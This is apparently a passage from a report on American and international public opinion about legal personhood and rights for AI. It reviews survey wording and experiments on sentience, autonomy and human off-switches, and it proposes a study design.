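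### Whether a person with an off-switch is still a person

People remain persons even though a government may quarantine them, but quarantine laws require reasons that concern the individual, and the individual can challenge them. If an owner could switch an AI off whenever it became inconvenient, the AI would be close to property, and Kurki counts freedom from being property among the main elements of personhood. An AI's status therefore depends much more on who can use the off-switch, and on what grounds, than on whether the switch exists.

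Children are a partial comparison, since they are persons even though adults can overrule them. But guardians are supposed to act for the child's benefit, and their power ends when the child grows up. A permanent override on AI would exist mainly for the benefit of others.

A public that wanted an unconditional override could still give AI a legal status short of personhood. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel warns that giving full rights to systems that may or may not be persons could expose humanity to extraordinary risk and sacrifice for beings that may not need those rights. One alternative he suggests is to treat such systems roughly as the law treats vertebrate animals. Californians can go to jail for wrongly killing a dog, but scientists can kill animals in experiments if they have a justification and oversight. Similarly, people would need a good reason to delete an AI and could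 not abuse it for fun.

Animal-like protection would leave humans with nearly all the control they have now, and a legislature could grant it without using the word "person". Juristic personhood is also compatible with a strong override, because states can already dissolve companies. Schwitzgebel, quoted by Alexander and Simon, objects that corporate personhood "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder". A legislator looking for votes might consider that an advantage, because the public would have less to accept.

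Under the fourth view, a stronger guarantee of human control therefore means a weaker legal status for AI. Suppose 60% of people told a pollster they would accept AI personhood if humans could switch off any AI at any time for any reason. They would have agreed to treat AI as a new kind of company or as well-protected property, but not as a new natural person. The result could support a modest law on AI-run companies, but a campaigner for natural personhood could not fairly count that 60% as supporters.

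### Control in one's own life

Some people may care less about a national off-switch than about whether they personally have to deal with AI. A law could give them the right to a human doctor, judge or bank clerk, or the right to refuse a contract with an AI person. EU data-protection law already gives people a limited right of this kind, to ask a human to review certain important decisions that a computer made alone.

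The best-known evidence that control affects acceptance comes from research on forecasting. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own judgement and an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even if only slightly. Allowing larger changes made little further difference.

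If people react to AI persons in the same way, a small opt-out might win over more of them than its practical effect justifies. A customer who could reach a human by pressing a button might not mind that an AI owned the shop. But the participants were deciding whether to use a tool for their own profit, and no rights were at stake. Consent of this kind also needs care, because if a token amount of control satisfies people nearly as well as a large amount, a government or company could give them only the token amount.

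Letting people choose whether to deal with AI persons does not protect them from harm by AI persons that others choose to deal with. A pedestrian could still be hit by a delivery van owned by an AI company, and a shopkeeper might still have to compete with one. Avoiding AI persons could also become inconvenient, as paying with cash has in places where most shops prefer cards. Someone who thinks only humans can be persons would object to the law even if they never met an AI.

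The public could also keep a broad right to opt out of dealing with AIs more easily if AIs were juristic persons, as companies are, rather than natural persons. Few people think it unjust to avoid doing business with a particular company. But if an AI were a natural person, a law that let shops turn it away for being an AI would look like discrimination, and courts might strike it down.

### Machines that can disobey

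Experiments on autonomous machines give some idea of how much control matters to people. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), which comes closest to testing an off-switch, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. It presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands.

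Participants who believed that the robots could disobey found robots in general more threatening, both to jobs, resources and safety and to human identity. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain this opposition, but the practical threats were often more important. This suggests that a credible off-switch could address much, though not all, of what people dislike about autonomous machines.

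In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a machine's independence from its feelings. In four experiments with 2,702 Americans, they described an imaginary assistant called Corion. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze entered the room, it woke up, stopped its calculations and began reading about wind. The Corion without autonomy stayed off until somebody needed it. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while the one without sentience felt nothing.

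| Experiment | What the description varied | Belief that AI may be harmful | Moral concern for AI | Support for banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | Autonomy | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
| 2 (256 people) | Sentience | Rose | Rose on one of two measures | Rose |
| 3 (741 people) | Both | Rose with autonomy only | Rose with each, though with autonomy on only one measure | Fell slightly with sentience |
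| 4 (1,451 people) | Both, without using either word | Rose very slightly, with autonomy only | Rose with each | No clear change |

The effects were modest. In the first experiment, autonomy raised the belief that AI may be harmful by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and raised agreement that people should treat AI well by about 0.6 points. In the fourth and largest experiment, autonomy accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm.

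The Corion most relevant to the control view is the one that can feel but cannot act independently. In the third experiment, people saw it as less harmful than a Corion with both capacities, and they agreed just as strongly that AI deserves good treatment. This suggests that limiting the independence of an AI people believe to be sentient might not reduce their sympathy for it. In the fourth experiment, sympathy was again about the same, but the difference in perceived harm disappeared.

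The results also suggest that human control could weaken the case for personhood. When Corion could not feel, taking away its autonomy reduced people's moral concern. People may not fear a bookkeeping agent that obeys every order, but they may also see it as a tool that has no use for rights. This would matter more for a bill that relied on sympathy than for one that presented personhood as a convenience for business.

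Fear did not reliably change policy preferences either. Participants who thought AI harmful were more likely to support bans on advanced AI, but making Corion autonomous did not increase support for bans in any of the three experiments that tested it. Złotowski and colleagues did find a change in opposition to research, perhaps because their robots could defy people, whereas Corion only had interests of its own. Reading about one assistant may not be enough to change anyone's mind about a global ban. If so, a description of a single off-switch may not win support for AI personhood.

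### A threat that an off-switch may not remove

People may also resist AI persons because they feel that machines are eroding what sets humans apart. Psychologists call this feeling distinctiveness threat. It differs from fear of harm, so even a perfectly safe AI could cause it.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu et al., 2025, *BMC Psychology*) reports three experiments on this threat with 920 people in China. In the first, which had 240 participants, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency (the capacity to think and act), another read that robots still had very little, and a third read nothing. The first group then rated abilities such as planning and communication as less essential to being human (4.65 on a seven-point scale) than did the group who read that robots had little agency (5.20) or the group who read nothing (5.01).

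The second experiment measured the threat directly by asking 350 people how much they agreed with statements such as one that robots blur the boundary between humans and machines. Average agreement was 5.10 out of 7 among those who read about highly capable robots and 4.09 among the others. The difference, about 0.84 standard deviations, is large by the standards of psychology. The greater sense of threat partly explained why the first group gave agency less importance.

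In the third experiment, all 330 participants read about progress in robotics. Some then read that robots' behaviour showed human-like agency, and others that the resemblance was superficial because the mechanisms were fundamentally different. Perceived threat averaged 5.66 in the first group and 4.02 in the second. A single paragraph about human uniqueness may therefore reassure people without any change in the law. But every participant read one text or the other, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the second text reassuring people and how much from the first alarming them.

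Participants seem to have protected their sense of being special by treating planning and thinking, but not feelings, as less important to being human. If people respond to capable machines by deciding that emotion is what makes humans distinct, a claim that AI has emotions will threaten that distinction. This would hurt a campaign for AI as a natural person much more than one for AI-run companies. The studies involved only Chinese participants and did not ask about legal rights, so this prediction still needs testing.

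An off-switch might help a little here too, since deciding when a machine may run sets people apart from it. But promising an off-switch also implies that the machine is powerful enough to need one. A bill that devoted many pages to quarantining dangerous AI might worry voters more than one that never mentioned quarantine.

Indirect evidence suggests that order in general calms people. In research reported by PsyPost, the threat from robots had no significant effect on people's desire for strict social rankings when the researchers had presented society as orderly. Yu, one of the researchers, concluded that governments should establish a stable and reliable system for governing robots. That is sensible advice, but an orderly society is not the same as control over robots, and people can lose interest in social rankings without agreeing to rights for machines.

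### An experiment that would test the view

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether assured control makes people more willing to grant AI personhood. The nearest is probably *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), which tested the effect of correcting common mistakes about legal personhood but did not offer participants any means of control, such as an off-switch. People became more favourable to several AI rights after reading the corrections. Telling them that some non-human entities already hold rights was among the most effective. However, participants may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted, as the article acknowledges.

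A direct test would vary both the control that people keep and the status that AI receives. Each participant would read one short description of a bill. For half of them, the bill would let certain AI systems own property, make contracts and be sued, as companies can. For the other half, it would recognise certain AI systems as natural persons with a right to continued existence. Within each half, the researchers would add one of four passages at random:

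- a neutral passage of the same length, about when the bill would take effect
- a legal guarantee that a human authority can suspend any AI immediately, with a review afterwards
- a right for everybody to refuse to deal with AI persons and to ask for a human instead
- a reminder of the participant's own agency, such as a request to describe a recent decision that they made for themselves, with no change to the bill

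The researchers would then ask whether participants would vote for the bill. They should ask separately whether participants believed the guarantee would work, how threatening they found AI, and whether they thought AI was eroding what makes humans special. Without these questions, it would be hard to tell why the guarantee had failed to raise support, if it did fail. People might not care about control, or they might care a great deal but not believe the off-switch would work.

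The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 35% support the company-like bill with the neutral passage and 43% support it with the legal guarantee. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.43 × 0.57) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 580

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The expression in the second brackets measures how much individual answers vary, and 0.08 is the rise. Eight groups of 580 make 4,640 people. Testing whether the guarantee helps one bill more than the other would take about twice as many people for a difference of the same size, because that comparison includes the random variation of four groups instead of two.

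If the legal guarantee raised support and the reminder did not, people would seem to want actual power over AI, and legislators would have to provide it. If the reminder raised support just as much, some of the apparent demand for control would be a demand for comfort. The guarantee might also lower support by drawing attention to danger. If the guarantee raised support for the company-like bill but not for natural personhood, the fourth view would be right only about the kind of AI person that is easiest to switch off.

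A one-off survey would still measure only opinion. To learn about consent, the researchers should show participants the best arguments against the bill, including the possibility that a court could order a suspended AI to be switched back on, and ask them again some months later. They should also tell participants what the guarantee would cost them, such as a yearly tax to pay for storage, hearings and monitoring. If support rose by eight points but the gain disappeared when participants were told of a $20 yearly tax, it would not be enough to get a bill through a legislature.

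## What polls find, and how the wording changes the answer

In February 2026, 70% of likely American voters agreed that AI systems must not become legal persons, and 13% disagreed. Three years earlier, 38% of American adults had supported legal rights for AI systems that could feel. The difference may come entirely from the wording, since the later question was about AI in general. Asking people to imagine that an AI is sentient can by itself roughly double their support for protecting it.

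The 70% comes from the full results of an online poll, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026). The 38% comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute has repeated several times since 2021. Martínez and Winter, in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and Dreksler and colleagues also asked about AI that can feel. Two other recent polls did not ask about such AI. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* covers people who had turned to AI for emotional support, and The Lion's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of registered voters for the Center Square, an American news service.

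| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez and Winter | 2021 | 1,061 US adults | Which of nine groups, including sentient AI, contain "at least some 'persons'"? | 33% included sentient AI |
| Martínez and Winter | 2021 | The same people | Which groups should be able "to bring a lawsuit in at least some possible cases"? | 35% included sentient AI |
| Sentience Institute (AIMS) | 2021 | US adults, balanced to match the census | "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs" | 37% agreed |
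| AIMS | 2023 | US adults, nationally representative | Legal rights for sentient AI | 38% agreed |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 825 US adults | Should an AI with subjective experience "have protection under the law from harm and mistreatment"? | 48% agreed, 28% disagreed |
| Verasight | September 2025 | 353 US adults who had used AI for emotional support | Should very advanced AI have limited rights, eventually human-like rights, or none? | 38% limited, 8% human-like, 34% none, 20% not sure |
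| Future of Life Institute | February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | AI "must not be granted legal personhood", and nobody should design AI that would deserve it | 70% agreed, 13% disagreed, 17% not sure |
| The Lion (Center Square poll) | June 2026 | US registered voters, from a poll of 2,585 people | Should AI always be a tool that humans control, or eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood? | 77% tool, 11% rights, 12% not sure |

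### Personhood and human control in one question

The statement in the February 2026 poll combines two claims, that AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood" and that engineers should not design AI that "would deserve personhood". Survey researchers call such a question double-barrelled, because it asks about two things but allows only one answer.

A voter might think that nobody should build an AI that deserves rights, but that the law should recognise those rights if somebody did. This voter accepts half of the statement and could reasonably have ticked "somewhat agree", "not sure" or "somewhat disagree". Another voter might want AI to remain property whatever its capabilities. Only the second voter is a firm opponent of personhood, and the results cannot show how many such voters there are. Most of those who agreed did so strongly (59% of all respondents), but they too were agreeing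 with both halves at once.

The statement on personhood was also the 21st of more than 30, and agreeing with any of them meant taking the sponsor's side. Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which inflates the results when every statement favors the same side. The 70% agreement with the personhood statement was unremarkable, since between 71% and 76% agreed with the other five statements in the same group, on subjects as different as personal data and freedom of speech.

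The share who disagreed may be too high as well. Each of the first seven statements drew strong disagreement from no more than 4% of respondents. Later in the questionnaire, 8% strongly disagreed that companies must not use AI to exploit children, and 10% strongly disagreed that AI must not curtail individual liberty. Hardly any voters can favour exploiting children, so some of these respondents were probably misreading the statements or clicking without thinking. The 9% who strongly disagreed about personhood may include many of them.

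An earlier question in the same poll is even less useful for measuring opinion on AI rights. Respondents chose between two paragraphs. In the first, AI should increase human freedom and should not have "legal rights like people", people should have strong rights over their personal data, and tricking users should be banned. In the second, innovation should come first, with regulation only after clear harm. The first won by 73% to 13%, with 14% unsure. But the second did not mention legal rights for AI, so supporters of AI rights had no option that matched their view. Someone who cared only about being able to delete their own data would also have chosen the first.

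The poll's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, endorses the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose principles the poll was testing, and its president co-wrote one of the main papers against AI personhood. This is a reason to examine the wording, but not to distrust the counting. The institute published every question with its results and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, some of which asked about politicians who do not exist. Its own summary lists more than 20 results but omits the one on personhood, which suggests that the institute did not write that question to produce a headline.

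The Center Square poll is independent of the Declaration but has a similar flaw. To choose legal rights for AI, respondents had to reject the option of treating it as a tool under human control. They could not ask for the combination of legal status and human control that the fourth view expects people to accept.

Human control of AI is very popular even when the question is not about rights. In an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). If most people in the Center Square poll picked their answer because it mentioned control, the result would have been close to 77% whatever they thought about personhood.

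The differences within the Center Square poll are more informative, since everybody answered the same question. Among Democrats and Republicans alike, 11% chose rights, as did about 12% of independents. Support was higher among people under 30, at 21%, and highest among Black respondents, at 24%. So far this does not look like the partisan split that some researchers predict.

### Questions about AI that can feel

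Martínez and Winter asked people to assume sentient AI existed and then compare it with eight other groups. It ranked last for both personhood and the right to sue.

| Group | Includes at least some persons | Should be able to sue in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in the respondent's country | 91% | 91% |
| Trade unions | 75% | 82% |
| Corporations | 54% | 67% |
| The environment | 54% | 61% |
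| Animals | 48% | 48% |
| Sentient AI | 33% | 35% |

Only 54% of participants agreed that some corporations are persons, although every American corporation is a legal person. About 9% would not even confirm that human beings in their own country are persons. Many participants must have been using "person" in its everyday sense, or were confused by a question that asked them to classify groups instead of choosing a policy. Lawyers read the word differently. In another survey, which Martínez and Winter cite, just over 6% of American law professors counted any artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law.

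The right to sue is a more concrete idea, so the 35% is probably the better measure of support for a legal status. The other 65% were not necessarily all opposed, because Martínez and Winter counted the answers "it depends" and "question unclear" as not endorsing the right.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the same participants put the law's current protection of sentient AI at 24 and the right level at 50. They put the right level for corporations slightly lower, at 48, even though far more of them would let a corporation sue. People evidently base the power to sue on something other than how much protection an entity deserves. They may see it as something organisations need to do business, which is closer to the practical view of AI personhood than to the view based on sympathy.

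The AIMS survey asked more directly about legal rights. In its first results, 37% of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 58% supported a global ban on developing it. Before the Sentience Institute published these results, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected about 15% and 24%, respectively.

"Legal rights" could mean anything from protection against cruelty to the right to vote. Dreksler and colleagues asked about these separately, including which ones an AI should have if the respondent were confident that it had subjective experience.

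| The AI should | Public agreeing | AI researchers agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Be accountable for its actions | 77% | 74% |
| Be cared for and protected like a pet | 55% | 48% |
| Have computing rights, such as access to energy and updates | 49% | 35% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 29% |
| Be free to act without being under others' control | 33% | 29% |

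About half of the public rejected autonomy, and nearly as many rejected civil and political rights. Only 28% opposed legal protection, while a quarter were neutral or did not know. Researchers were somewhat more supportive of legal protection than the public and less supportive of everything else. But only about 340 members of the public and 230 researchers answered each of these questions, so differences of a few points between the groups mean little.

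The survey also shows that support for protecting AI depends on whether the AI is assumed to have subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues asked the same people whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake, including AI with and without subjective experience. Among the public, 43% agreed for AI with subjective experience and 22% for AI without it. Among researchers, the shares were 46% and 12%. The 38% in the AIMS survey would therefore probably have been much lower without the word "sentient" in the question.

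Even when people were asked to assume that AI could feel, support for protecting it was far below the 91% who wanted to protect animals' welfare, and closer to the 49% for businesses. This weakens the view that concern for machines that can feel will bring them rights.

Verasight's question offered a middle option, "limited rights", with protections and obligations as examples, and made no assumption about feelings. More respondents chose this option than no rights at all (38% to 34%), but the gap is within the 6.8-point margin of error. Only 8% thought AI should eventually have rights similar to those of humans.

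All 353 respondents to Verasight's poll had used AI for mental-health or emotional support, so they do not represent the country. Pew Research Center found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support. If 46% of that group want some rights for advanced AI, as in Verasight's sample, those supporters make up less than 5% of all adults. The 8% support for human-like rights is more informative, because other Americans are unlikely to be more enthusiastic than people who confide in AI.

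### Respect for an AI that people want banned

In the 2023 AIMS results, 71% of American adults agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, and 69% supported a ban on developing it. Many people must have held both opinions. If 71% were in favour of respect, 29% were not. Even if all of those 29% supported the ban, they would account for only 29 of its 69 points, and the other 40 would have to come from people who favoured respect:

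71% + 69% − 100% = 40%

This is the minimum overlap. It would be about 49% if the two opinions were unrelated, and could be as large as 69% if everyone who wanted the ban also favoured respect.

A person can consistently hold both opinions, because one is about whether to create sentient AI and the other is about how to treat it once it exists. Someone can want to ban human cloning and also believe that a cloned child should have the same rights as any other child. Respect for sentient AI can even be a reason to ban its creation, since an AI that nobody builds cannot suffer.

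People who think like this could have agreed with the Future of Life Institute's statement. Telling engineers not to design AI that would deserve personhood is a sensible precaution only if some AI could deserve it. Some of the 70% may therefore believe that a sentient AI would have a claim to rights, and want to prevent anyone from building one.

In the poll, 38% of adults supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% wanted nobody to build it, so at least 7% held both views. These people would be awkward allies for a campaign to create AI persons. Since 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, at least 33% held that view but did not support legal rights. A law against mistreating AI might satisfy many of them, and they would have no obvious reason to support personhood as well.

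These minimums are approximate. The AIMS survey ran twice in 2023, and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) put support for the ban that year at 62%, presumably because it used the other round. With that figure, the minimum share holding both opinions falls from 40% to 33%. AIMS percentages also leave out people who answered "No opinion". If 10% had no opinion on each question, about 64% of all adults favoured respect and 62% favoured the ban, so at least 26% held both opinions. Making both adjustments lowers the minimum to about 20%.

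Support for a ban also depends on the wording. In late 2024, 57% of a sample from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, supported the ban in the AIMS survey. Six months earlier, Dreksler and colleagues had asked people from the same website whether governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 31% agreed while 41% disagreed. Excluding those who were neutral or did not know raises the 31% to about 43%, still well below 57%. One reason may be that many of Dreksler and colleagues' participants could also support milder measures. Two-thirds of those who considered immediate regulation of such AI favoured it.

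### Who takes part

Martínez and Winter also recruited through Prolific. Both teams used its representative-sample option, which matches participants to the population on a few characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. Pauketat and colleagues tested how well this works by putting the AIMS questions to two groups of Americans in November and December 2024. The first was 1,510 people from Prolific, and the second was 1,099 people the polling company Ipsos and its partners had recruited to match the census on education, income and region as well.

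| | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Believe that sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Have no religion | 22% | 36% |

The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. People from Prolific showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. They were also more liberal and better educated, but age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI together accounted for only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. Researchers therefore cannot make a Prolific sample nationally representative just by giving more weight to religious people or to those who have never used a chatbot.

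Prolific surveys may therefore understate how much ordinary Americans would do for a sentient AI. In 2021, about a third of Martínez and Winter's participants endorsed personhood, while 37% of the AIMS sample supported legal rights. These results fit that explanation, but the difference in wording could explain such a small gap just as well. Politics might instead raise the Prolific figures, since Martínez and Winter found that liberals were more likely than conservatives to endorse personhood for sentient AI, though they were not more likely to endorse the right to sue.

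The sample of AI researchers has a different weakness, low participation. Dreksler and colleagues emailed authors from leading machine-learning conferences and journals, and 6.2% of those who received the invitation ended up in the survey. The email mentioned AI but not consciousness or rights, so it should not have attracted unusually many people with strong views on either. But researchers who would spend half an hour on a survey for a $50 voucher may still differ from those who would not.

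None of these problems is large enough to turn minority support for AI personhood into a majority. They matter more for closer results, such as the 48% for legal protection, where national support could easily be above or below half.

### Outside the United States

Every survey in the first table covers only Americans. Martínez and Winter mention earlier research in Japan, China and Thailand, where, as in the United States, only a minority favoured any legal rights for robots. Even if Japanese people are more inclined to see feelings in lifeless things, most did not favour robot rights. But the research dates from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, when the robots most people had in mind could not hold a conversation.

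The lack of recent international polling is a serious gap, because two of the most prominent official proposals to give AI a legal status came from the European Parliament and the Argentine government. Polls of American voters are a poor guide to what Argentines think of a company without human directors. Countries also differ in how much people trust courts and companies, and that trust could affect people's opinion of AI persons at least as much as their beliefs about machine minds do.

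### Whether opinion is changing

One study suggests that Americans became more opposed to AI rights when chatbots arrived. Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, asked whether a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task that a human can should have the same rights as a human being. Most people disagreed in both 2021 and 2023, and they disagreed more strongly in 2023.

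Each round had only about 500 participants, though, and they were recruited through different services. According to TBR News Media's *What does the American public really think of AI?*, Google closed the survey service that Jones and Skiena had used in 2021, so they switched to Prolific. People on Prolific show less moral concern for AI than a national sample does, so the switch may have caused some of the apparent change of opinion.

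The AIMS survey gives a better comparison because it has used national samples throughout. Support for legal rights was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2023, well within sampling error, even though moral concern for AI rose over the same period. Support for banning sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, and sampling error is unlikely to explain an eight-point rise in surveys of more than 1,000 people. Americans seem to have become more concerned about how people treat AI and more eager to prevent sentient AI, but no more willing to give it rights.

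It is harder to say how support has changed since. The Sentience Institute ran another round in 2025, but Pauketat (2026) mentions it in *2025 End of Year Summary* without giving results. The Verasight and Center Square polls don't show the trend either, because they asked different questions. The difference between the 38% from 2023 and the 11% from June 2026 is not evidence that support collapsed, because the earlier survey asked about sentient AI and the later one made people choose between AI rights and human control.

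The figures for young people are no better as a forecast. People under 30 are the age group most favourable to AI rights in the Center Square poll, but the Los Angeles Times reports that they are more worried about AI than people over 60. As they get older, their worries could outweigh their sympathy. Even if they kept their current opinions and every later generation shared them, support on the Center Square wording would eventually reach only about 21%.

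### How much support each right has

When polls ask about AI in general, without assuming that it can feel, roughly one American in ten supports personhood or human-like rights. The estimates range from 8% to 13%, despite large differences between the samples. This is the firmest result in the polling, and it suggests that a vote on natural personhood would be hard to win soon. The size of the opposition is less certain. Both polls that found at least 70% opposed asked about personhood together with something else. The only poll that offered limited rights as an option found that 34% wanted no rights, and its respondents were probably more sympathetic than average.

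If people assume that an AI is sentient, about a third would let it sue or count it as a person, and a similar share would give it civil and political rights. Slightly more (37% or 38%) support unspecified "legal rights." About half support legal protection from harm, and about 70% agree that it deserves respect. The order of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages, and it suggests that people are willing to respect and protect a sentient AI but are more reluctant to give it power over its own affairs or theirs.

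Opposition therefore looks firm against an AI that votes or acts without supervision, but rather soft against a law that protects a sentient AI from abuse. Only 28% of the public objected to legal protection in Dreksler and colleagues' survey. But all of the more favourable answers assume that the AI is sentient, which most people do not currently believe, so it would be misleading to quote the 48% in a debate about today's chatbots.

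None of these surveys covered the legal status that legislatures seem most likely to consider, a type of company run by AI, with the AI's developer still liable for the harm it does. Such a company would need the right to sue, which 35% would give to a sentient AI. It would also have to answer for its actions, which 77% wanted from an AI with experiences. Support might be much higher in a poll that described the company's duties before its rights and left out sentience than it has been for any question about "personhood". But people might dislike the idea of a company with nobody in it, however the question is worded.

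## What changes people's minds about AI rights

Swiss citizens vote on every change to their constitution, so a referendum on AI rights is easier to imagine there than in most countries. In *Earning Their Rights!*, Schenk and Müller (2025) asked whether people would support basic rights for AI in such a vote. They surveyed a convenience sample of 502 people in German-speaking countries and a random sample of more than 2,300 Swiss residents. They consider whether support might depend on AI's nature, such as whether it can think or feel, or on its usefulness to society, through which a system could earn rights.

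If people's views on AI rights depend mostly on their beliefs about AI's nature, supporters have to persuade them that machines have minds. If those views depend mostly on AI's usefulness, AI rights could win support without anyone settling whether AI can feel, but a few bad accidents could undo that support. Trust in developers may matter in both cases, because most people have to rely on companies to tell them what their systems can do and how safe they are.

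A survey can show which opinions go together, but not easily which came first. Someone who already favors AI rights may persuade themselves that AI is useful. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each person reads, so that the groups differ only by chance and in what they have read.

### Ninety-eight seconds of reading

The most direct experiment on AI rights, now a few years old, is *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*. Gabriel Lima and colleagues recruited 1,270 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants rated 11 possible rights for future AI systems or robots, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They then spent an average of 98 seconds reading one of four illustrated messages, chosen at random, and rated the rights again.

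| Message | Participants | Effect on support, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Some non-humans, such as companies and a river, already hold rights | 306 | 0.44 |
| The law does not require a legal person to be human | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholars disagree about what legal personhood requires | 286 | 0.14 |
| Women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other humans | 382 | 0.13 |

Before reading the messages, participants on average opposed ten of the 11 rights, most strongly the right to own assets (−0.98) and the right to life (−0.96). They supported only protection from cruel treatment (0.17). After the messages, average opposition to all ten was weaker, but none had average support. About 17% of the participants who had opposed AI rights overall ended up in favour overall.

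These figures probably overstate the messages' effect. Every participant read one, so nobody knows how much the ratings would have changed if people had just answered the same questions twice. The comparison between messages is more reliable because participants were assigned to them at random. Ratings rose by an average of 0.41 points after the message about companies and rivers and 0.13 after the one about women, slaves and children, a difference of 0.28 on a scale that spans four points.

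Lima and colleagues doubt that participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted to hear had much influence, because ratings rose consistently instead of moving in different directions. But participants who were trying to please the researchers would also have raised their ratings consistently. A message saying that companies can sue and sign contracts makes the desired answer fairly obvious, and suing and signing contracts were two of the three rights on which that message had the largest effects.

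The message comparing AI with people whom the law once refused to recognise did worst, though a campaigner for AI rights might think of it first. This is possibly because participants saw no connection between the history of human rights and software. The comparison with companies did best, which fits the view that personhood will come as a practical tool. It may also offend fewer people, since it does not compare anyone's ancestors to AI.

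All four messages leaned towards granting rights, and no participant read an argument against them. Participants gave their second ratings immediately after reading, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later.

### What a sentence can do

Lima and colleagues also varied how they described each right. For the right to enter contracts, the wording affected support about as much as the most effective of the four messages. Participants saw an indirect statement, such as "Valid contracts can have robots as parties", a statement about what robots should be able to do, or one that used the word "right". Before participants read the messages, support for the indirect version was at least 0.46 standard deviations higher than for the other two. The most effective message, which was about companies and other non-humans, raised support for the same right by 0.44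 standard deviations.

After the messages, the smallest gap between the indirect wording and the alternatives was only 0.16. Participants may have had no settled opinion about robots and contracts at first and taken one from the phrasing of the sentence, then relied on that phrasing less after a minute or two of information.

Indirect wording did not always increase support. The indirect version of the right to life, that nobody should be able to turn off or kill robots (or AI programs), was less popular than the other versions by at least 0.21 standard deviations. This version also made it clearest what people would be giving up, so its lower popularity is modest evidence that fear of losing control lies behind some of the opposition to AI rights.

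Support for protecting robots from cruelty was at least 0.39 standard deviations lower when the statement called that protection a right than when it used either of the other wordings. Lima and colleagues infer that people disapprove of cruelty to machines but don't want machines to have a right against it. A welfare law like those for animals would fit that preference.

The researchers repeated the study with 164 people chosen to resemble the American population by age, gender and region. The order of popularity of the rights was similar, especially before the messages. But all these participants answered before ChatGPT existed, when "AI programs" would have meant something quite different to them.

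### Electricity before votes

*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2022) examines which rights people grant robots most easily. The survey, conducted in 2020 and 2021, asked 439 people (200 in the United States, 97 in the European Union and 142 from Asia) about 20 possible rights. A statistical analysis sorted nearly all of the rights into two groups, based on which answers rose and fell together.

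The larger group contained 13 rights that the researchers call sociopolitical, including voting, owning property, earning fair wages and not being permanently terminated. Participants were much less willing to grant these than the six rights in the smaller group, which mainly concern keeping a robot working. The smaller group included access to energy, software updates and the ability to process data, as well as protection from abuse. About 80% of participants agreed that robots should have these four rights.

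De Graaf and colleagues accept that participants may have treated these items as operating requirements, much as a car owner would agree that a car should have petrol. They also suspect that people objected to the abuse of robots partly because it damages somebody else's property. Someone who gave both answers for those reasons could consistently vote against every bill on AI personhood, so the result should not be read as 80% support for robot rights.

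People who expected robots to become highly capable also tended to support the sociopolitical rights. The researchers divided participants into three clusters according to their opinions. In the largest cluster, of 245 people, the belief that robots will have feelings accounted for 19% of the variation in support for these rights. In a cluster of 93 people who saw robots mostly as machines, expectations of robots' thinking abilities mattered more. This suggests that different people need different evidence before they will consider rights for AI.

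But these are correlations, and the one experiment that allows a comparison points to a weaker effect. Pauketat and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which people read descriptions of an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the experiment that varied only sentience, readers rated Corion's capacity to feel at an average of 69 out of 100 when it was described as having feelings and 6 when it was described as having none. Moral concern for AI in general was only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when Corion had feelings, and across the series the descriptions had no consistent effect on support for banning advanced AI.

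Participants may have accepted the story about Corion without applying it to real machines. Even so, shifting their beliefs about one AI by more than 60 points barely changed their opinions about AI policy. If this is typical, convincing the public that a particular chatbot can feel would be only a small part of a successful campaign.

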